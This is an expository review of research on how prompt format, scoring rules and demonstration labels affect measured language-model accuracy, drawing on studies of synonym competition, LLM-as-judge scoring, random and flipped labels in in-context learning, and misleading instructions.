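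Suppose a prompt contains the bath question without its options, and the model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.50, "puddle" 0.04 and "whirlpool bath" 0.02. "Bathtub" is not one of the options, so the evaluator records "puddle", the most probable option. A second prompt lists the options, and the model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The recorded answer changes from wrong to right, even though the model gave most of its probability to some kind of bath under both prompts (0.52 and 0.55).

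Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when synonyms cannot have changed the recorded answer. At most, synonyms of the second-placed option could hold all the probability that falls outside the listed options. The answer is therefore safe if

1 − total probability of the listed options < P(top option) − P(second option)

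With the first prompt, the left side is 0.94 and the right side is 0.02, so competition between synonyms could have changed the answer. With the second, the values are 0.10 and 0.20, which rules this out. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options and gave instruction-tuned models two examples, competition could have affected no more than 5% of answers on any of three datasets. But for some base models, listing the options lowered accuracy even though it moved probability onto those options. Format therefore also affects this kind of score in ways other than competition between synonyms.

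Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to divide each option's probability given the question by its probability after a string typical of the task, such as "? the answer is:". Brown and colleagues had used the same ratio on three datasets, but with a bare "Answer:" as the string. On OpenBookQA, the largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% with raw probabilities, 43.8% with per-token likelihoods and 58.0% with the ratio, all without examples. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 42.8% with the ratio, higher than the largest model with raw probabilities.

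The ratio did not make the models less sensitive to format, though. On Zhao and colleagues' 15 SST-2 formats, it raised the average score of each of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, but the standard deviation across formats rose for seven of them and fell only from 15.7 to 14.0 points for the largest. Part of the rise occurred because the smaller models had originally scored not far above 50%, so their scores had little room to vary.

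One experiment also casts some doubt on whether competition explains the ratio's success. Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect, so that the model had to assign a probability to the same sentence after each option. Because there is only one string to score, synonyms cannot compete. If competition had been lowering the raw scores, reversing the questions should have raised them to about the level of the ratio. Averaged over the eight models, they rose only from 71.9% to 72.7%, while the ratio scored 74.8% on the original questions. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have lowered accuracy.

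### Twelve templates, scored in two ways

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. They tested seven instruction-tuned models. Four are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, and the other three are the commercial models GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice (ARC Challenge, OpenBookQA and GPQA Diamond). In the other three, the model writes its own answers to questions about novels and film scripts (NarrativeQA), competition maths problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

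Each benchmark had 12 templates, based on paraphrases by GPT-4o. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, in whether they labeled the options with letters or numbers, and in how they asked for the answer, for example with "I select:" or "Final answer:".

For multiple-choice questions, conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the options. For NarrativeQA, it counted the words an answer shared with the reference, so "Fifty years" earned half marks if the reference was "50 years". For MATH, a program extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. SimpleQA had no conventional scoring. In the alternative scoring, the model wrote an answer and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the answer matched the reference.

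The difference was largest for Gemma 2 on ARC Challenge. With conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points around an average of 90%. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range cannot have so small a standard deviation. It is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

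The models' rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average agreement between rankings under different templates, where 1 means every template ranked the models identically.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
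| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Hua and colleagues also report higher judged figures, between 0.90 and 0.95, for all seven models on the multiple-choice benchmarks. But the commercial models had no conventional scores on those benchmarks, and including them makes the ranking easier to preserve if they beat the open models under every template, as their ARC Challenge averages suggest. The like-for-like figure for GPQA Diamond was 0.50, so the order of the four open models still depended a good deal on the template.

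On MATH, the conventional program was as stable as the judge because it already accepted equivalent answers, so stable scores don't require a language model as judge. Newer models don't explain the stability either, because the judge also cut the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

The multiple-choice comparison changes both the scoring method and whether the model writes an answer, which it does under the judge but not under conventional scoring. A simple program that read the chosen letter from the written answer might also have removed much of the variation, but Hua and colleagues did not test one on these benchmarks.

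### What a lenient judge could hide

A judge that accepted every answer would produce a standard deviation of zero, so stable scores alone don't show that the judge is accurate. Hua and colleagues had three students grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the judge agreed almost perfectly with the students' majority verdict, so leniency can't explain much of the stability there. Agreement was weaker on NarrativeQA, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but the students agreed with each other only slightly more (0.69).

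The students' grades also show that a stable average can hide many changes. On 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 14% on ARC Challenge and 48% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues stress the other 73%, on which the grade never changed, as evidence of robustness. Twelve templates give an answer many chances to change, so a single rewording would change far fewer than 27%. But someone who asks one hard question cares about that answer, and can learn little about it from an average in which gains and losses cancel out. Sadrieh's experiments showed the same kind of cancellation.

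The judge also accepts answers in the wrong format. It would mark "The best choice is B, because..." as correct, but that answer would break a program that expects the single letter B. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the use. The judge can also add some variation. On ARC Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

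### Changes inside the model

Two studies from 2026 measured what a new template does to a model's internal calculations. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models. They masked words in a question and its options and recorded how the score of the right answer changed. This gives the joint effect of any group of words. For two words it is:

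joint effect = score with both − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

They repeated the calculation with a slightly different template and measured how much the larger effects changed, on a scale from 0 to 2. In one case, they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template for a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

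The 50 models scored between 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.75 (Mistral-7B-v0.3). Within a family, larger models were more stable, and nearly all instruction-tuned models were more stable than their base versions. Adding examples to the prompt also improved stability, and for most models the first example helped most. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, were less stable than ordinary ones.

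Most of the larger effects changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues regard this as hidden instability, but it could also mean that their measure picks up many changes with no practical consequence. The measure does have some relation to behaviour, because models with lower scores also gave the same answer across templates more often.

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each dataset. For all but two small GPT-2 models, the template explained more of the variation in the right answer's raw output score than the question did. This result can overstate the template's effect on the models' answers, because a template that lowers the scores of all the options equally adds to that variation without changing any answer.

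Their other evidence is more direct. They followed pairs of prompts with the same meaning through the layers of the model and found that the internal representations moved further apart. To a first approximation, this distance limits how much the output can change:

change in log-probability ≤ sensitivity of the output to the representation × distance between the representations

A large limit does not guarantee a large change, so Liu and Chu forced the two representations to match at one layer. This reduced prompt sensitivity, which means at least some of it must come from how the model processes the prompt rather than from how answers are scored. Typos shifted the representations most, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation. Paraphrases shifted them least, probably because they leave most of the tokens intact.

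### When the rewording changes the question

Some apparent sensitivity arises because the new wording changes the question slightly, not because of the model or the scoring. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, had two small open models write nine variations of each of 11,469 factual questions. When asked at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, Llama 3.1 correctly answered Khartoum. Given a variation about the vaguer "geographical location", it gave a vaguer answer, "Sudan's confluence".

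Medical tests have the same difficulty. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reworded questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark, for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models. GPT-3.5's share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when synonyms replaced the original terms, and to 94.2% when the sentence structure changed. In one case, restructuring the prompt changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which was correct, to pulmonary oedema. That error would matter to a patient, but the study is weak as a measurement because it used 100 questions and old models, and relied heavily on how similar the answers' text was to the reference. It also replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", which is not a synonym.

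### Which changes still matter for stronger models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt. They made four kinds of change to the prompts: typos and other damage to words, extra characters such as quotation marks around the prompt, added text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. The table shows how many points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

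| Model | Damaged words | Extra characters | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Extra characters hurt the two commercial models far less than the open ones. Damaged words hurt all the models about equally, regardless of size. Paraphrases had little effect, except on GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

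The paper concludes that the leading models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. That conclusion is fair for damaged words but too strong overall, since Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest average loss of all eight models. The typo test was also severe, giving each word a 50% chance of an error. Before the damaged questions were accepted, a model and human graders checked samples and found nearly all of them still answerable.

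These figures also have scoring problems. Each uses the worst result in its group, and each result comes from a single run, so chance somewhat inflates the losses. The models had to reply with an option's letter, so some of the losses may come from replies in the wrong format, which Hua and colleagues' judge would not have penalized.

Reasoning step by step helped only a little, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points under three kinds of word damage. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, although this includes cases where only two nearly equal models swapped places.

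Both commercial models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) provides a more recent check, using choices such as whether to protect a watercolour or a dog from the rain. Its results held up when Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 262 of the prompts, but one rewrite of each is a mild test. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that newer systems rarely need carefully made examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format, the structure of the conversation and the tools available. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) treats part of the problem as fixable by training, and trains models on the same question in multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended form.

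### What follows for GPT-3's scores

Brown and colleagues scored most multiple-choice tasks by per-token likelihood, generally in one format. Holtzman and colleagues' rerun lets us check how much the measured benefit of size depends on the scoring rule. The table, calculated from their zero-shot results, shows how many more points the 175-billion-parameter model scored than the 2.7-billion-parameter one.

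| Task | Raw probability | Per-token likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 16.0 | 16.6 | 15.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 27.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| HellaSwag | 23.1 | 35.8 | 19.3 |
| TREC | 17.8 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| SST-2 | 9.9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

On OpenBookQA, switching from raw probability to the ratio raised both models' scores by about 25 points and left the gap between them almost unchanged. The larger model also scored higher under every scoring rule on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage. On TREC and SST-2, where the model sorts texts into fixed categories, the larger model's advantage nearly disappeared under the ratio. Those two results are weak evidence because each comes from one template and the scores do not rise steadily with size. With the ratio, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 32.4% on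 TREC, while the model half its size scored 61.6%.

No scoring rule was best on every task, so some published scores could be too low because they used the ratio, and others because they didn't. On COPA, the largest model scored 82.8% with per-token likelihood and 89.2% with the ratio. On the easier half of ARC, where Brown and colleagues used their own version of the ratio, the model scored 63.3% with Holtzman and colleagues' version and 73.5% with raw probability.

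Scoring can also exaggerate the benefit of examples. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that even one example, together with a list of the options, moves probability onto the listed answers. Some of GPT-3's improvement from zero-shot to one-shot may therefore come from putting answers it already favoured into the wording that the scoring counts. This applies mainly to tasks whose answers are phrases with many synonyms.

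Hua and colleagues' method cannot be applied directly to GPT-3 to find out how much of its prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. All the models they tested, including the older ones, had been instruction-tuned and could be expected to answer a question. A base model like GPT-3 may continue a question with more questions, so letting it write freely would introduce new failures that depend on the prompt.

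## Do the examples need correct labels?

If demonstrations only help a model identify a task it can already do, their answers should not need to be correct. Min and colleagues tested this in 2022 by keeping the inputs in the demonstrations and choosing the labels at random. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations with random labels still generally led to better scores than no demonstrations. Later experiments found much larger losses on some tasks and models, so the small average loss does not mean that the labels have no effect.

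### The random-label test

Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. One dataset contains sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative. With random labels, a sentence about rising revenue might be marked "neutral".

Min and colleagues ran this test on six models: GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), MetaICL, GPT-J (6 billion), two models from Meta's fairseq project (6.7 and 13 billion) and GPT-3. MetaICL is GPT-2 Large trained further for in-context learning, on many tasks that were each laid out as demonstrations followed by a question. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. The classification scores are macro-F1, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one.

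MetaICL lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suspect that its extra training led it to use the simplest features of a prompt, such as the format, and ignore the pairing of inputs and labels.

They also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points. Random labels had about the same effect with hand-written templates or a different number of demonstrations, except that the loss in classification rose to 4.4 points with only four demonstrations. Using more than eight demonstrations barely raised scores, even with correct labels. That would make sense if extra examples mainly help to teach the mapping from inputs to labels, and the models were not learning it.

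### Direct and channel prompting

Min and colleagues used each model in two ways, which is why they count 12 models. In direct prompting, the usual method, the model reads the new input and the experimenter picks the label it finds most probable:

direct: choose the label c with the highest P(c | x₁, c₁, …, x₁₆, c₁₆, x)

Here x₁ to x₁₆ are the inputs in the demonstrations, c₁ to c₁₆ are their labels, and x is the new input. Channel prompting reverses the order. Each label comes before its input, and the experimenter picks the label that makes the new input most probable:

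channel: choose the label c with the highest P(x | c₁, x₁, …, c₁₆, x₁₆, c)

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, derive this from Bayes' rule:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) × P(c) ÷ P(x)

P(x) is the same for every label, and they assume all labels are equally common, so P(c) is the same too. Only P(x | c) can affect the choice. Their example is the review "A three-hour cinema master class." The direct method compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" after the review, while the channel method compares the probabilities of the review after each of those sentences. If the review has a probability of 3 in a billion after "It was great" and 1 in a billion after "It was terrible" (invented numbers), the channel method gives "great" a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% and chooses it.

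With 16 demonstrations on the film reviews of SST-2, GPT-2 Large averaged 58.9% with direct prompting, 66.8% with calibrated direct prompting and 85.0% with channel prompting. In the worst of 20 runs, channel prompting scored 83.1%, while both direct versions scored close to chance. But on DBPedia, a 14-topic task, channel prompting scored lower than calibrated direct prompting, at 58.5% compared with 71.1%.

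The choice between a direct and a channel model affects the random-label test. Wrong labels in the demonstrations can lead a direct model to repeat them, but not a channel model, which never has to produce a label.

### What else the demonstrations provide

If correct pairs add so little, the benefit of demonstrations must come from something else. Min and colleagues kept the labels random and removed other features of the demonstrations on nine of the datasets.

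The researchers first replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences from a collection of news text. This lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points with GPT-J under both methods and with MetaICL under the channel method. On multiple-choice tasks, direct GPT-J did worse with these demonstrations than with none. Min and colleagues think relevant inputs help because they make the task more like ordinary text prediction, in which the earlier text is usually on the same subject.

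Next they restored the inputs and replaced the labels with random English words, such as "unanimity" and "wave" for the financial sentences. Direct models lost 5 to 16 points, while channel models lost 0 to 2. A direct model has to produce one of the real labels, so including them in the prompt helps.

Finally, they gave the model only the inputs or only the labels. Both versions did about as badly as using no demonstrations, or worse. Input-label pairs seem to show the model that a label should follow the new input, even when the labels are wrong.

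Min and colleagues report that up to 95% of the gain from demonstrations can survive without correct pairs. They calculate the surviving share as follows:

share kept = (score with altered demonstrations − score with none) ÷ (score with correct demonstrations − score with none)

If a model scores 35 with no demonstrations, 55 with correct ones and 54 with altered ones (again invented), it has kept 95% of the 20-point gain. The real 95% comes from MetaICL with direct prompting in classification, where the demonstrations paired unrelated sentences with random labels from the right set. In multiple choice, the same method kept 82%. With channel prompting, relevant inputs paired with random English words kept between 75% and 87% of the gain, depending on the model and the type of task. A model can therefore keep most of the gain without relevant inputs or without the real label words, depending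 on the method, but it needs the paired format in either case. The 95% is the most favourable figure and comes from a model specially trained on prompts of this kind.

### Two answers on whether the model learns

Min and colleagues say that whether a model learns from its prompt depends on what counts as learning. If learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the demonstrations, their results suggest that the models do not learn new tasks at test time. If it includes adapting to the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, and predicting more accurately as a result, the models do learn. The strict definition corresponds to task learning, while the broad one includes task recognition and fits the earlier claim that demonstrations locate a task the model can already do.

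Min and colleagues did not expect random labels to work on tasks the model had not learned during pretraining, and they warned that in-context learning might fail on those tasks altogether.

Someone with 16 unlabelled reviews could label them at random, use them as demonstrations and get much of the benefit of correctly labelled ones. Min and colleagues therefore argue that researchers had underestimated what models can do without labelled data.

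### How far does the result go?

The evidence for GPT-3 is limited. Min and colleagues could afford to test it on only six datasets, with three random sets of demonstrations. Three of the datasets were for classification, covering textual entailment (RTE), paraphrase detection and hate speech in tweets. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 did only slightly better than guessing on RTE even with correct labels, so replacing them with random ones could not lower its accuracy much.

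The same problem affects the smaller models. Min and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that GPT-2, GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter fairseq model, when used with the direct method, were no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. Including those results lowers the average performance loss but doesn't show that a model can do a task while ignoring the labels.

The effect of random labels also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on the financial sentences, and performance also clearly fell on some of the hate-speech datasets.

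Another objection is that random labels are sometimes right. With two possible labels, half are right on average, and about one prompt in ten will have at least 11 right out of 16. Over many prompts, however, the right and wrong labels cancel out and carry no information about the mapping, which weakens this objection. The test with every label wrong also avoids the problem. Most of its results support Min and colleagues, except GPT-J's loss of nearly 10 points in classification.

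### Measuring the effect of correct labels

Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that Min and colleagues had generalised too far from averages. They used two measures of their own. The first, sensitivity, is the slope β₁ of a straight line fitted to accuracy as the percentage of correct labels, s, goes from 0 to 100:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × s

Across 17 classification datasets, the average slope was 0.309, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower performance by about 31 points. The slope was close to zero on some datasets and reached 0.815 on one hate-speech dataset.

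The second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER), compares the loss from random labels with the whole gain from correct demonstrations:

GLER = (correct labels − random labels) ÷ (correct labels − no demonstrations)

On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they need, GPT-J scored 49.2% with correct labels, 28.1% with random labels and 21.6% without demonstrations. Of the 27.6 points gained from correctly labeled demonstrations, 21.1 depended on the labels being correct, a ratio of 0.76. Kim and colleagues cap this ratio at 1, which it would exceed whenever random labels did worse than no demonstrations.

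The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on six of their datasets with direct prompting and 16 demonstrations. Shuffled labels are the correct labels of the same 16 demonstrations in a new order, so the number of each label stays the same.

| Dataset | No demonstrations | Correct | Random | Shuffled | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 49.4 |
| TREC (question types) | 21.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 30.4 | 17.9 |
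| Financial news | 29.6 | 71.0 | 20.2 | 44.8 | 18.3 |
| Hate speech | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 87.7 | 14.0 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 44.6 |
| Medical question pairs | 49.5 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 44.9 |

On SST-2, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by 37 points, leaving it far below its score without demonstrations. Min and colleagues' datasets did not include SST-2 or TREC, but they did include RTE and the medical questions, on which GPT-J did hardly better than guessing even with correct labels. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern across their datasets, with the model barely able to do the task where sensitivity was below 0.1.

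The hate-speech row, where the slope was steepest, is poor evidence that GPT-J learned from how the examples paired posts with labels. Most posts in this dataset are not hateful, so always giving the most common label gets about 89% right. Random labels make the other labels much more common in the prompt, which can shift the model's answers regardless of which post has which label. When the labels were shuffled, which breaks the pairing but keeps the mix of labels, GPT-J scored higher than with correct labels. In the financial news row, random labels lowered the score by 51 points, and shuffled labels lowered it by about half as much. Kim and colleagues noticed this problem and repeated the test on the unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label. The average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

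Part of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from the choice of score. On the hate-speech dataset, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 16.5 points but its macro-F1 by only 3.9. Kim and colleagues also used mainly direct prompting, and sensitivity to incorrect labels fell when they switched to the channel method or used calibration. It also fell when prompts described the task in more detail, because the model then depended less on the labels to identify the task.

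Min and colleagues replied that Kim and colleagues had estimated the random-label score by interpolating from results with wrong labels. That is true of the fitted slope, but the random-label scores in the table come from labels that Kim and colleagues drew at random.

Random labels could lower the two models' scores by very different amounts on the same task. On SST-2, GPT-NeoX scored 88.3% with correct labels and 84.9% with random ones, a loss of about 3 points, while GPT-J lost 37. No single figure therefore describes how much labels matter.

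### Changes that accuracy can miss

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the test on LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters. They measured both accuracy and the log probability the model gave the right answer. They drew the random labels from the training set, so common labels stayed common, and tried every number of demonstrations that fit in the context window.

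Wherever a model did better than guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always significantly lowered the natural log of the probability it gave the right answer. On SST-2, the average drop for the largest LLaMA-2 was 0.51, which means the probability typically fell by about 40%. If it fell from 95% to 57%, the model would still give the right answer, so its accuracy would not change. In other cases accuracy fell too, sometimes almost to the level of guessing.

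Kossen and colleagues offer four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. Min and colleagues did not measure probabilities, used 16 demonstrations, tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and reported some scores that were close to guessing. The second reason is only partly fair, because Min and colleagues did vary the number of demonstrations for MetaICL and GPT-J. The third is more important for scale. The largest LLaMA-2 did worse with random labels on all nine tasks, while the smaller models showed almost no difference on some of them. Kim and colleagues had found that sensitivity to labels rose with size only up to about 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, but they tested size on six datasets and ran GPT-3 only once.

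### A model can use labels and still tolerate errors

A model that performs well despite some wrong labels may still be learning from the correct ones, just as a person working out a rule from 16 examples may notice that two are wrong and ignore them. *MIR-Bench* (2025) tested 15 models on inferring a pattern from many examples, some with incorrect answers. The models were fairly robust to the errors, even though the task required them to use the examples.

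*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a similar tolerance in instruction-tuned models, whose scores it compares as the share of correct demonstrations changes:

| Model | No demonstrations | None correct | A quarter correct | Half correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 56.8 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 90.5 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.1 | 80.2 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
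| Gemma-4 2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.1 | 28.8 |

The largest Qwen model scored about the same with half the labels correct as with all of them correct, but it lost almost 20 points when none were correct. Comparing only the first two conditions would have missed this effect. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 62 points with no correct labels. Both models evidently used the labels, though a minority of correct ones was enough for them to do the task. The smallest Gemma model did worst when every demonstration was correct, so correct examples do not always help.

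Random labels can also be much less harmful than other incorrect labels. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested three base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on whether a description fitted a dog, a cat, a bird or a fish. Accuracy was 78 to 92% with correct and balanced labels and 45 to 73% with random ones. When all eight demonstrations had the same label, the models misclassified every animal whose correct label was different. Liu argues that models treat the labels in the prompt as a list of the allowed answers, and random labels usually include all of them. This would explain much of what Min and colleagues found, but not why random labels did so much worse than correct ones in Liu's experiment.

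How the examples are chosen also matters. Min and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most had little in common with the new input. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, gave models the labelled examples most similar to each new political text, which clearly raised scores on two of three datasets. Choosing the most common label among those examples, without using a language model, produced 74 to 93% of the gain, so the labels in this kind of prompt contain much of the answer.

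Min and colleagues left open whether their result would extend to tasks where the model writes its own answer. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), which tested two models that process audio, suggests that it often won't. Shuffling the answers among the demonstrations made the models clearly worse at transcribing speech but hardly affected their recognition of emotions. The models kept to the required output format in both cases. A model can learn the short list of emotion labels even from wrong examples, but a transcript has to match its own recording.

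### Instructions that describe the wrong task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran a similar test with wrong instructions. They wrote more than 30 templates for RTE, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates asked the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second sentence. Misleading ones asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant ones put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long.

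They fine-tuned ALBERT, T5 and T0 (an instruction-tuned version of T5) on 4 to 256 examples, and also tested T0 without any. They prompted only GPT-3 with demonstrations, 16 at a time, so most of their results do not come from in-context learning.

The fine-tuned models learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. Misleading templates gave mixed results, and the models usually did far worse with templates that had no added text. GPT-3 performed practically the same with proper, irrelevant and misleading instructions. This is weak evidence about GPT-3, because Webson and Pavlick ran only one random seed and could not match its published few-shot score. The 16 demonstrations also showed GPT-3 which answers to give, so the instruction was less necessary.

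T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, was given no examples. It still scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so if it had judged the grammar, it would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

Webson and Pavlick took such results as a sign that models do not understand instructions as people do, assuming that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that people also tended to judge whether one sentence followed from the other when the text between them was irrelevant. When that text was a remark about Middle English, people scored 79%, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. Good performance with irrelevant instructions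 therefore does not distinguish models from people.

When given misleading instructions, people did what the instruction asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned version of T5) and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to keep judging whether one sentence followed from the other. GPT-4 was closer to people, though its behaviour varied a lot between instructions.

Mishra and colleagues found that newer models can also fail to follow a definition that conflicts with a category's usual meaning. When they swapped the definitions of categories such as "rally" and "march" in a prompt without demonstrations, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 11% of the time and the original meanings 56% of the time on news reports of protests. Changing the labels on a fixed set of demonstrations changed the models' answers, and the models followed the new definitions substantially more often when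 the demonstrations matched them. Someone who redefines a category therefore needs to relabel the examples too.

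## Can a model learn from a prompt what it did not already know?

Language models are trained on many film reviews, so classifying them well is poor evidence that a model can learn something new from a prompt. Tasks on which the model's earlier training is useless or misleading provide better evidence. In a 2021 post on the Stanford AI Lab's blog, "Extrapolating to Unnatural Language Processing with GPT-3's In-context Learning", Rong replaced ordinary answer words with characters that were neither letters nor digits. Wei and colleagues used a similar method on 18 models from OpenAI and Google in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), and added a harder test in which the demonstrations contradict what the model learned in training.

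### Swapping the labels

In this flipped-label test, Wei and colleagues labeled praise "negative" and complaints "positive" in the demonstrations. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label in a bare template of "Input" and "Output". They kept the original correct answers for the test questions, so a model that ignored the demonstrations would keep its usual score, and one that followed them perfectly would score 0%.

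On a question with two possible answers, a fall in accuracy to 50% could mean that the conflicting demonstrations reduced the model to guessing, or that it is giving every input the same label. A score far below 50% fits neither explanation, because to be wrong that often, a model has to tell good reviews from bad ones and then give the opposite label. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for scores below 50%.

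Swapping the labels in the demonstrations changed the answers of the strongest models most. Averaged over six datasets, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label swapped. It followed the demonstrations on most questions but not all, since it would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer. The lowest score among the base models of Google's PaLM family was 31%. Small models changed their answers much less and often stayed above 50%. GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, so the demonstrations had cancelled its prior knowledge without replacing it.

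Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. They count GPT-3 among the small models, despite its 175 billion parameters, because it behaved like the smaller members of its family. This makes the claim partly circular, because they used a model's results to help decide whether it counted as large. OpenAI also had not disclosed the size of text-davinci-002, and outsiders could not tell whether it shared GPT-3's base model. PaLM provides the best evidence for scale, since its three base models (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data and differed only in size.

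*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on other model families, with and without instruction tuning, and found the same trend. It presents the trend partly as a weakness, because labelling errors in a prompt mislead larger models more easily.

### Labels that mean nothing

When Wei and colleagues ran the unrelated-label test with "foo" and "bar" as the labels, large models lost very little accuracy and small models lost much more. Additional demonstrations also helped large models more than small ones.

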